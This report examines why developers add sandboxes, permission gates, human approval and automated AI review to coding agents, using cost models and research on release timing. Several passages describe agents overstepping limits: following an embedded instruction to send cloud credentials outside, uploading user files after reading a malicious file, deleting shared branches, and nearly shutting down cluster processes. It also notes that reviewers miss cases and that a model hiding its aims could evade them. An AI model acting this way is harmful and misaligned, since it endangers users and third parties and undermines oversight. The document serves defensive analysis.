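# Incentives for AI developers to adopt containment and approval controls before deploying agents

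## The controls, and who pays for them and when

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions such as running commands or changing files rather than only answering questions. Companies use agents to write software, process purchases and handle support tickets. An agent's mistakes can directly delete data or leak passwords, so developers can add controls that limit what the agent can reach or hold an action until a person or a second AI model approves it.

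A developer can build these controls before releasing an agent, add them afterwards or leave them out. The usual explanation for delay is that the developer pays for the controls at once, while the benefits come later or go to other people. Whether that is right depends on what the controls do, what they cost and who pays for them.

### One task, from request to action

A chatbot produces text and stops, whereas the software around an agent's model treats some of the model's text as instructions. The model names a tool and gives its inputs, the software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model for its next output, until the task is finished. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries say this connection to other software distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI, because it lets the system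 act without a person stepping in each time.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in the shop's payment code. The agent reads the test and the files around it, including a settings file that contains the customer database password. It edits the payment code and runs a command that executes the test. The test still fails because a software library is out of date, so the agent downloads a newer version from a public server. The command and the download can both affect things outside the project folder, and most controls apply at those two steps.

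The model developer trained the underlying model, and the product developer built the coding agent around it. OpenAI and Anthropic do both for their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, while other companies build products on models they buy from others. "Developer" alone means either role. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems or for its customers. The programmer is the user. The shop's customers are third parties because they neither made the agent nor chose to use it, but a leaked database harms them.

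### What each control can stop

Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Its main form is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts the agent's access to files, networks and credentials. In the payment task, the sandbox acts when the test command runs and again when the agent contacts the server. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read most of the computer but write only inside the project folder. Their network traffic goes through a separate program that passes requests only to approved addresses. The sandbox limits both files and network because, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, an agent with open network access could send out the keys it can read, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

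A sandbox works regardless of why the agent attempts a harmful step. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine set-up steps, an instruction to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have prevented this, because the instruction came from the legitimate user and gave the model-based defences nothing unusual to detect.

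A sandbox is weakest at the connections it allows. Anthropic's office-work agent, Claude Cowork, must reach Anthropic's own servers to function. An outsider reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that approved address to an attacker's account. A sandbox also does not protect what is inside it, so in the payment task it would not stop a bad edit to the payment code.

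A permission gate is a rule that stops a class of actions until someone or something gives permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox setting, which fixes what the agent can technically do, from its approval policy, which fixes when the agent must stop and ask. In its standard setting, Codex freely edits files and runs commands inside the project folder, but stops before editing anything outside the folder or using the network. The payment task would therefore pause at the download. A gate depends on how well its rules describe dangerous actions. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, reported that a sizable minority of users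 inside OpenAI had written that rule.

A human approval step requires a person to accept an action, such as a download, before the agent carries it out. This control can catch actions that are permitted but unwanted. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code archive, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. A user who reads that command knows which they meant and can refuse it. The step fails when the person cannot interpret the command or has stopped reading, which engineers call approval fatigue (Anthropic's users accept more than nine in ten prompts). It also fails when the harm comes before the prompt. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from an untrusted project run before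 Claude Code showed the user any prompt.

Automated review replaces the person with a second AI model that checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's version. File reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewer because they change nothing or are easy to reverse, while shell commands and web requests go to it. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it into a bad decision. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines only what the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. That second sample is small, but in most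 of the misses the reviewer detected the danger and misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

The controls work best in combination. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no permission. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer never examined the actions inside the sandbox, and the researchers warn that a model deliberately hiding its aims could act there or make a harmful request look benign.

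### Costs and benefits, party by party

Building a sandbox takes the most engineering time. Anthropic reports putting more effort into containment than into any other way of limiting the damage an agent can do, and the parts it wrote itself failed more often than the established tools they were built on. Deployers also do some of the work. On certain Linux systems, an administrator must install extra packages and change a security profile before Claude Code's sandbox will start, and each new tool or server may need its own exception.

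The functions a product loses to these controls are harder to price. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so any start-up failure made the whole product unusable. Anthropic later fixed this by moving part of the agent outside the virtual machine. The isolation also protected corporate customers from some risks but exposed them to others, because it hid the agent from the security software they use to monitor their machines.

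Approval prompts take up users' time, which can lead users to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues describe people switching to a mode with no sandbox and no prompts because the restrictions frustrated them. OpenAI, discussing its code-review agent, says defences often fail because they are so impractical that users choose not to use them. A control that costs the developer little but frustrates users can therefore provide much less protection than it seems to at release.

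Automated review shifts the cost to computing, because every check is an extra call to a model. The developer's pricing determines whether the developer or the user pays for it. In August 2026 Anthropic took on this cost for Claude Code users on four subscription plans by no longer charging them for the reviewer's computing, and it planned to do the same for enterprise and cloud customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

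Finally, controls delay release, and a developer that releases later gives up income, customers or learning. Learning matters because some faults appear only in use. Anthropic, for example, noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. Its engineers also write that as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team, the loss from not deploying them grows so large that the calculation "tips heavily toward adoption", provided the products can be safe.

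In return for these costs, approval and review mainly make accidents less likely, and containment mainly limits the damage. Some benefits arrive much sooner. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, and among its team and enterprise customers, users of automated review submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). Those customers chose to turn the feature on, so the busiest programmers may have been the first to adopt it. Both figures also compare one control with a more irritating one, so they do not show that agents with controls earn more than agents without them.

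| Cost or benefit | Main source | Who bears or receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering time | Sandbox; to a lesser degree gates, prompts and reviewer | Product developer; model developer if it trains the reviewer | Before launch, then with each new feature |
| Set-up and upkeep | Sandbox, permission gate | Deployer | At installation and with each new tool |
| Later launch | Any control that must be ready first | Model and product developers; users who wait | Between the possible and the actual launch |
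| Interruptions | Human approval step | User; deployer, through paid time | Throughout use |
| Lost functions | Sandbox, strict permission gates | User and deployer; product developer, through lost sales | From the first day of use |
| Computing | Automated review; little for a sandbox | Developer, deployer or user, depending on the price plan | At each reviewed action |
| Longer unattended work | Sandbox or automated review in place of prompts | User and deployer; developers, through sales | From the first day of use |
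| Fewer accidents | Permission gate, human approval step, automated review | Deployer, user and third parties; developers, through reputation and liability | At an unknown later date |
| Smaller accidents | Sandbox | The same parties | At an unknown later date |
| Reusable tools | Sandbox code that a developer publishes | Other developers | After publication |

### Costs that fall on others

An external cost is harm that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. If the coding agent leaks the shop's customer database, the harm to the customers is an external cost. A developer that spends money to prevent the leak protects the customers but receives no payment from them.

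The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review prepared with help from over 100 experts, describes a market failure in which developers do not pay all the costs their products impose on society. It argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. Competition worsens the problem, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability law could make developers pay these costs, but according to the report it is uncertain whether existing law does so, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

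This argument covers general-purpose AI, and its worked example is non-consensual intimate imagery. It gives a reason to expect too little spending on safety but doesn't measure the shortfall. It applies unevenly to coding agents. If an agent wipes the shop's database, the shop is a paying customer and can switch to another developer, but the people whose details leak have no contract to cancel. Bengio and colleagues also observe that repairs after deployment disrupt operations. Adding a control once an agent is in use can therefore cost more than building it early, which gives even a self-interested developer some reason not to wait.

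### Why a developer's own use is deployment

Deployment means giving an agent work that has real effects, whether for customers or inside the developer's own company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as the use of a system to perform tasks and generate value only within the organisation that created it. They point out that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones, because the company knows its users and controls the environment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that build them before they are available to anyone else.

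Kwon and Casper show that California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but separately require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and report on them every quarter. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use as an open question, while Kwon and Casper think it probably does, based on the Act's wording on systems put into service for "own use".

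The definition of deployment affects both timing and incentives. If a company adds a control after months of internal use but before public launch, the control is early when measured from the launch but late when measured from the agent's first real work. The company also gets more of the benefit from controls on internal use, because it would bear more of the losses itself. For example, Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of the company's own computing cluster and from deleting training jobs that occupied hundreds of specialised chips.

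### Four claims to test

The incentive argument contains four claims, and evidence can support some of them without the others.

1. The costs of controls are immediate. This would be wrong if controls were nearly free, or if they raised sales or output from the first day by more than they cost.
2. The benefits come later. Formal models express this as a trade-off between income now and losses from accidents in the future; savings that show up at once would count against it.
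3. Many of the benefits go to others. This weakens wherever accidents mainly hurt the developer or its paying customers, or wherever courts, insurers and buyers make the developer pay.
4. Controls therefore arrive after deployment. Dates can settle whether they arrive late, but the word "therefore" needs separate evidence about the cause.

Anthropic's products show why the date a control was adopted is not enough to infer the developer's incentives. Claude Code launched with permission gates and human approval, and Anthropic added a sandbox after users had grown careless with the approval prompts. Claude Cowork had a full virtual machine in its first version. Anthropic faced much the same competitors with both products, and its engineers attribute the difference to the users, because programmers can usually judge a command while office workers often cannot. A developer may also add a control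 late because it did not know about a fault until people used the product, or because the reviewing model was not yet good enough to trust.

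## Models of a single developer choosing when to add controls

The simplest economic models of release timing consider one developer and ignore its rivals. The developer can delay release until a control is ready, release immediately and add the control once the agent is in use, or release and never add it. An invented example shows when each choice is most profitable. Published models of software, security and AI then show which of the example's results depend on its particular assumptions.

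### An invented example

Suppose a company has finished a coding agent that would earn $1m of profit a week, and a sandbox for it would take 12 weeks to build. Waiting for the sandbox costs the company $12m in lost profit and $3m in engineering, a total of $15m. Releasing now and adding the sandbox after 12 weeks costs $5m, because engineers then have to fit it around features customers already use.

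The agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000m accident in a year of use without the sandbox, and a 2% chance with it. The sandbox therefore reduces the expected loss by $80m a year (8% of $1,000m). Using the agent without the sandbox for twelve weeks adds $18.5m of expected loss (12/52 of $80m). The remaining 2% chance is the same under every choice, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Choice | Engineering and lost profit | Avoidable accident loss | Cost to society | Cost to a developer that bears share *s* of the loss |
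|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay release | $15m | $0 | $15m | $15m |
| Release, then retrofit | $5m | $18.5m | $23.5m | $5m + *s* × $18.5m |
| Never add the sandbox | $0 | $80m | $80m | *s* × $80m |

Delay has the lowest total cost for society, meaning the developer, its customers and third parties together. The developer's own totals are different because it pays all the engineering and delay costs but only a share *s* of the accident's cost, through damage to its own systems, lost customers or legal claims.

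The developer's choice depends on *s*, the share of the loss it bears. Never adding the sandbox costs it the same as retrofitting when 80*s* = 5 + 18.5*s*, which gives a share of about 8%. Retrofitting costs the same as delay when 5 + 18.5*s* = 15, which gives about 54%. The developer therefore never adds the sandbox if its share is below 8%, retrofits it if its share is between 8% and 54%, and delays release if its share is above 54%. At a share of 30%, for instance, never adding the sandbox costs the developer $24m, delay costs $15m and retrofitting costs $10.5m.

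Most of the damage in this example comes from developers that never add the sandbox. Retrofitting it costs society $8.5m more than delay, while never adding it costs $65m more.

If the accident would cost $300m and everything else stays the same, the sandbox avoids $24m a year in expected losses, of which $5.5m falls in the first 12 weeks. Society's cost is still $15m for delaying release, but falls to $10.5m for retrofitting and $24m for never adding the sandbox. Retrofitting is now best for society, and a developer that bore the entire loss would choose it too. Retrofitting is better than delay for accidents below about $540m, so in those cases adding a control after release is not evidence of bad incentives.

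The example is heavily simplified. It counts the developer's lost profit as society's whole cost of waiting, although users also lose by waiting and some of the profit may go to a rival. It spreads the accident risk evenly over the year, although a new agent may have few users or many undiscovered faults at first. It also assumes that the sandbox neither attracts nor deters customers, and that the developer knows the odds of an accident exactly, learns nothing from the agent's use, and can always pay its share, even of a $1,000m bill that might bankrupt it.

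### Selling first and fixing later

Software companies faced a similar choice long before AI agents. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that can release a product early with more bugs and then invest in patches, which correct software already in use. Writing a patch is a fixed cost, and sending it to another customer costs almost nothing, whereas a manufacturer that recalls a faulty appliance pays for every repair. A software firm with a large market therefore has more reason to release early and patch later. The paper finds that market size does not affect how much quality a firm provides in markets for physical goods.

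Doubling the number of customers in the invented example has the same effect. Suppose lost profit and accident losses both double while engineering costs stay the same. Delay then costs $27m, and the avoidable loss from 12 weeks without the sandbox is $37m. The developer retrofits at any share between about 4% and 60%, compared with 8% and 54% before. With more customers, the developer is more willing to add the sandbox at some point but less willing to wait for it.

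Arora and his co-authors also find that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, contrary to the usual complaint about buggy software. The reason again appears to be market size. A monopolist charges a high price and sells fewer copies than would be socially best, so it gains less from releasing early and spreading the cost of patches across the copies sold. On this account, an earlier release can be better for society even with more bugs, because customers benefit from using the product.

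That conclusion carries over to agents only where the harm falls on people who benefit from the agent. Customers who expect bugs will pay less for the product, which gives the seller a reason to limit them. Third parties' losses don't affect the price, so if those losses are large, early release can be bad for society even though every customer is happy with it.

An earlier version by Arora and colleagues (2003) adds that investment in patching and early entry reinforce each other: a firm that can repair its product well can afford to release it sooner. A developer of agents that invests heavily in monitoring and fast updates may therefore release earlier as a result. (The same version finds that a rival can bring release forward, a question for models of competition.)

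*Patching the Cloud* (2015) finds that a seller that bears more of the cost of defects is not necessarily more careful. It compares a traditional vendor, whose customers run the software themselves, with a vendor that runs the software for its customers over the internet. The second vendor bears a larger proportion of the costs of defects, yet it maximizes profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them. It also earns more profit than the traditional vendor.

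The 8% and 54% thresholds assume that only *s*, the developer's share of the loss, changes. But many agents run at least partly on the developer's servers, and a different business model may raise both the developer's share of the loss and its profit. If profit in the original example rose to $2m a week, delay would cost $27m and retrofitting at most $23.5m, so the developer would not wait even if it bore 100% of the loss.

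### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set timing aside and ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. The firm chooses its spending, *z*, to maximise

net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Here *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance after it spends *z*. *L* is the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. The term in brackets is the reduction in risk, so the formula is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent. Extra spending always reduces the risk, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The firm should stop when one more dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar.

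In one of their cases, the attack is certain to succeed without further spending, the loss *L* is $400,000, and spending *z* dollars cuts the chance of success to 1/(0.00001*z* + 1). The best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the risk. If the firm bears only a quarter of the loss, or $100,000, even its first dollar saves it no more than a dollar, so its best choice is to spend nothing. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm can therefore spend much less than a quarter of the right amount on protection.

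In the original model, *L* is only the firm's own loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later restatement, describes an extension in which *L* also includes the external cost, which is the losses of other organisations and individuals.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. They left open whether this limit holds more widely. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that it does not. Under the model's original assumptions, the best amount can approach 50% of the expected loss, and loosening them slightly allows almost 100%. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should spend on containment.

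In the second of the two families, protecting a very vulnerable system is so expensive that the firm does best to leave it alone. This result is less famous but may matter more for agents. With a loss of $400,000 and the same productivity of spending as before, the firm spends money only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. A developer whose agent reads untrusted web pages all day might skip a filter that would stop few attacks for the same reason. The model doesn't include the option of holding the agent back.

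The model also leaves out time. Gordon and Loeb state that every decision and outcome happens at once, so being first to market brings no advantage. In the invented example, their formula gives the sandbox a net benefit of (0.10 − 0.02) × $1,000m − $3m, or $77m. A developer that bore only 4% of the loss would build it, because spending $3m would save $3.2m. In the full example, the developer waits for the sandbox only if it bears more than 54% of the loss. Nearly all the difference comes from the $12m of lost profit and the cheaper alternative of retrofitting, and very little from the engineering bill.

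The model also assumes that a firm already has some security and can add more in small increments without a new fixed cost. This assumption fits adding rules to a permission gate, but it fits building a first sandbox badly, because a sandbox protects nothing until most of it works. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that a large enough fixed cost would lead the firm to invest nothing, and they exclude catastrophic losses from the model.

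### Testing with a small group first

A developer can also release an agent to a few people and watch what happens. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this choice over two periods. In the first, a single developer decides how many people may use its AI system. A larger group raises the chance of discovering how harmful the system is, up to a size at which discovery is certain. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

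The developer charges a price equal to the full benefit that a user expects. It suffers no more of the system's external harm than any other member of the public. If the price exceeds the harm that the developer itself expects to suffer from one more user, it skips the test and releases to everybody at once. Otherwise it tests, accepting a loss on the early users to gain information.

A planner acting for society uses a much stricter threshold for skipping the test, because it counts the harm to all *N* members of the public as well as to the developer. With 99 members of the public and a price of $100, the developer would skip the test if each extra user caused the developer less than $100 of expected harm, while the planner would skip it only if the expected harm to each person was below $1.

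When both the developer and the planner test, the developer generally chooses a larger test group. Each weighs the value of the information against the cost of exposing one more user, but the developer ignores most of that cost. If the chance of discovery rises with the square root of the group's size, a developer whose ratio of benefit to cost is twice the planner's picks a group four times as large, up to the size at which discovery is certain. A public trial with a great many users can therefore be a sign of too little caution, even if it is a real test.

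Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about external harm. Optimism has the same effect as bearing a smaller share of the loss. In the invented example, a developer that bore the entire loss but thought the sandbox prevented only a quarter of the harm it really prevents would act as if *s* were 25%, and would retrofit. Making developers pay for accidents cannot fully correct a mistake about how likely accidents are.

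The case for testing depends on learning something that can't be learned in a laboratory. The paper quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the risks real and said "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". In the invented example, suppose the company releases its agent to a tenth of its customers during the 12 weeks and still pays $3m for the sandbox. Compared with full delay, this adds $1.2m in profit and $1.8m in expected accident losses, so society benefits overall if the lessons are worth more than about $0.6m. The company would also learn from a full release, but that would expose ten times as many people to the risk.

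### Slow adoption when harm may be irreversible

In that two-period model, the developer can withdraw the system after the test, and a withdrawn system does no harm in the second period. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider the case where switching back may be impossible. They model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster occurs, each sector that has switched cannot switch back with probability *η*.

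When potential damages are large, a planner should let a sector switch only if

*αQ*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> measure the quality of the old and new technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if so. The bracket is the long-run loss to a sector that cannot switch back. It depends on the damage *δ*, the discount rate *ρ* and the growth rates *g* of the two technologies.

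Waiting has value only if some sectors may be unable to switch back. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero, the right side would be too, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, and adoption should spread from the least dangerous sectors to the most dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years for it, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come.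 The result reverses for sectors in which the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits.

Firms in the model adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the uses that harm society most are not necessarily the ones that harm the firm. The paper's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

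These periods are illustrations for an entire economy, so they don't apply to the launch of one product. They also depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and accept that society might learn more from early use. Gans (2024) considers that possibility and, according to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, argues that learning from use may justify faster adoption if adoption remains reversible. The disagreement is about whether people learn about the harm mainly by using the technology, and whether they can still undo its effects by then.

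### Which assumptions fit agents

The assumption that patching is cheap fits some controls better than others. A developer that runs its own automated reviewer can improve it once for every customer, much like the software firm in *Sell First, Fix Later*. A sandbox also requires each deployer to do set-up work, so its costs rise with the number of customers, as they do for physical goods. Changing the product's structure can be expensive too, although containment can be added after release, as it was with Claude Code's sandbox.

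If retrofitting is more expensive, a developer that bears a large share of the loss may add the sandbox before release instead of after, but one that bears a small share may never add it. If retrofitting cost $10m in the invented example instead of $5m, the developer would delay release if it bore more than 27% of the loss, down from 54%, and would never add the sandbox if it bore less than 16%, up from 8%. Above about $11.5m, retrofitting is never the developer's best choice. The developer then delays release if it bears more than 19% of the loss and otherwise never adds the sandbox.

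Learning from use also partly applies to agents, as Anthropic's discovery of approval fatigue showed. A developer can use its own staff as a small test group, but the lessons may not apply to customers with less technical skill. Rare accidents are even harder to learn about. At a 10% chance a year, the agent in the example has about a 98% chance of getting through a 12-week test without an accident, so an accident-free trial would provide little evidence about whether it needs the sandbox.

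The models treat reversibility as the ability to stop using a system, not the ability to undo what an agent has done. Guerreiro and colleagues ask whether a developer can withdraw a system, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask whether a sector can stop using it. A developer that hosts its agent can usually switch it off within minutes, but that does not recover a leaked customer database, a payment to a fraudster or files that had no backup. Where an agent's actions can cause such permanent damage, being able to withdraw it later is a weak argument for releasing it early.

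Other actions, such as editing a file whose earlier versions the company keeps, are easy to undo. A developer can therefore set a different release date for each kind of action. Suppose payments, deletions and other permanent actions bring in 20% of the agent's profit but account for 90% of the avoidable loss. Holding back only those actions for 12 weeks costs $2.4m in profit and $3m in engineering, and the agent's other actions add $1.8m in expected accident losses. The total cost to society is about $7.2m, less than half that of full delay. On these figures, the developer would choose the same plan at any share above about 7%, so its interests would mostly match society's.

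The plan works only if the developer holds back the right actions. Acemoglu and Lensman's point about the order of adoption also applies here. A developer that ranks actions by its own losses will guard against deleting a customer's files before it guards against exposing third parties' data.

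## Models of competition and of the supply chain

Developers of agents usually have rivals, and many build on another company's model or sell their own model to other companies. A developer that waits to deploy can lose customers to a rival, but it can also learn from the rival's mistakes. In a supply chain, the company best placed to prevent an accident may not be the one that pays for it.

### Losing business to a rival

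In the invented example, waiting 12 weeks for a sandbox cost the developer $15m. Suppose that some customers also sign long contracts with a rival during those weeks, costing the developer another $10m of profit and raising the cost of delay to $25m. Releasing at once and retrofitting the sandbox costs $5m plus the developer's share of an $18.5m expected accident loss. Even if the developer bears the whole loss, this comes to $23.5m, so it still retrofits. To make it wait, a court or regulator would have to charge it more than about 108% of the harm.

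A smaller loss of business has a weaker effect. If $4m of business goes to the rival, the developer waits when it bears more than about 76% of the accident loss, compared with 54% when it has no rival. If the rival gains more than $8.5m, the developer waits only if it has to pay more than the full accident loss.

For society, the $10m is mostly a transfer, because the rival earns what the developer loses and the customers still have an agent to use. Some of it may be a real loss, for instance if the rival's agent is less useful or costs more to run. But retrofitting costs society $8.5m more than delay, so delay is still better unless more than $8.5m of the $10m is a real loss. This assumes that the rival's agent is no more dangerous. If the rival has no sandbox, customers who switch still run the risk of an accident, and the developer's caution protects fewer people.

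Now suppose the rival is an identical company facing the same choice, and each company bears all of its own accident losses. The developer's costs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $15m | $25m |
| Developer releases now | $13.5m | $23.5m |

Releasing now saves the developer $1.5m whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position. Both therefore release and pay $23.5m each, although each would pay only $15m if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding agreement to wait would save each company $8.5m.

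*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) attributes the loss from early release partly to firms ignoring harm to others, which they would do even without a rival, and partly to each firm trying to release before the other. A tax equal to the harm corrects only the first problem, whereas a minimum quality standard can correct both. A compulsory waiting period makes matters worse in Qi's model, because firms must stop development when they announce that a product is ready, and they announce sooner to avoid falling behind. A rule that let developers keep building their sandbox during the wait would avoid that problem.

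### When two firms release too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses release dates in more detail. In its model, two identical firms each have a finished AI product that may be unsafe, and each can release it in the first of two periods or wait. A safe product earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes an accident in the period of its release, and the firm pays for part of the damage. Everyone then knows the product is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it.

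A firm that waits can test its product privately in the first period. The test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a fault. The two products may share faults, since many AI products are built on a few underlying models. If both firms are on the market, they split it equally, unless one released a safe product first, in which case that firm keeps more than half.

Choi and colleagues focus on cases where an early release loses money on average in its first period. Suppose a safe product earns $100m a period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it $450m, and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If only one firm releases in the first period, its expected profit for that period is $80m − $90m, a loss of $10m. If the test finds every fault, the firms also learn nothing extra by releasing early, so their combined profit is highest when both wait.

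Either firm may still release early to secure a larger share of the later market. That larger share is worth

later profit × chance that both products are safe × (first mover's share − 50%)

The chance that both products are safe matters because a firm whose rival has an unsafe product gets the whole later market anyway. That chance is 72% when the products' faults overlap moderately (a correlation of 0.5). This example weights the two periods equally.

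| First mover's later share | Value of going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $14.4m | Both firms release early |
| 60% | $7.2m | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | $3.6m | Both firms wait |

At a 70% share, going first is worth more than the $10m loss, so each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Each then expects to earn $39m over the two periods, compared with $44m if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

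At 60%, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If both release, they split the market and its risks, so each has an expected first-period loss of $5m, compared with $10m for a firm that releases alone. Going first is worth $7.2m, which justifies a $5m loss but not a $10m one. A firm therefore releases early if it expects its rival to do so, and otherwise waits. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to a fear of missing out, and find that this fear greatly widens the range of conditions in which both firms release too early.

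Shared faults make a race more likely when the test is perfect. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete later and the first mover's advantage is more likely to matter. At a 63% share, going first is worth $8.3m if the products' faults are unrelated and $10.4m if they are identical. That increase is enough to make a race certain when it was previously only possible.

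Choi and colleagues give several reasons why the first mover in AI might keep a large market share. Early users supply data that improves the product, and a company with better AI can use it to develop the next version faster. Personal agents that have learned a user's habits are also harder to replace. However, they don't measure the advantage, and they cite an argument by the economists Hagiu and Wright that the data effect may be weak in some markets. Their model therefore shows the effects of a large first-mover advantage, but not whether agent developers have one.

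### When firms wait for a rival to go first

If the test is less reliable, a rival's release becomes more informative. Suppose the two products share all their faults, the test finds 70% of unsafe products, an unsafe product costs $600m and the first mover keeps 55% of the later market. The other figures stay the same.

If one firm releases early, it expects to earn $4m, while the other learns whether its own product is safe without taking any risk and expects $36m. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects $9.4m. So neither firm wants to go first, although an early release would raise their combined profit from $18.8m to $40m.

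Competition can also delay release beyond the date that would maximise the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues give an example in which an accident costs a firm as much as one period's profit and the two periods count equally. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises from 50%, the firms go from being at risk of racing to waiting too long. Above about 73%, neither firm would release early even if they coordinated. At 60%, they switch from racing to waiting when the first mover's share falls below 75%.

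Waiting may be good for society even when it reduces the firms' profits. Social welfare is highest when neither firm releases early, provided that an accident would do enough damage and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first.

The motive to wait depends on how quickly a rival's experience reveals a fault. In the model, an unsafe product always causes an accident in its first period, but a rare fault in an agent could stay hidden through months of a rival's use.

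Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm a monopolist should pay for. If *D* is the damage to society and *C* is the benefit to customers for each dollar of the firm's profit, the right liability is *D*/(1 + *C*). When customers gain as much as the firm does, a firm that causes $1 billion of damage should pay $500 million. If it paid for all the damage but received only half the benefit, it would be too cautious. Liability at this level also gives two competing firms the right joint incentive, but either may still release early to beat the other. They therefore suggest regulating risky releases directly and weakening first-mover advantages, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download.

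The firms in this model can find out whether a product is safe, but they can't make it safer. The results are about launch dates, so they don't directly predict whether a developer would build a sandbox.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Other models let firms choose how much to spend on safety. This line of work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a reason to cut back on safety precautions because finishing first is so valuable. In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other.

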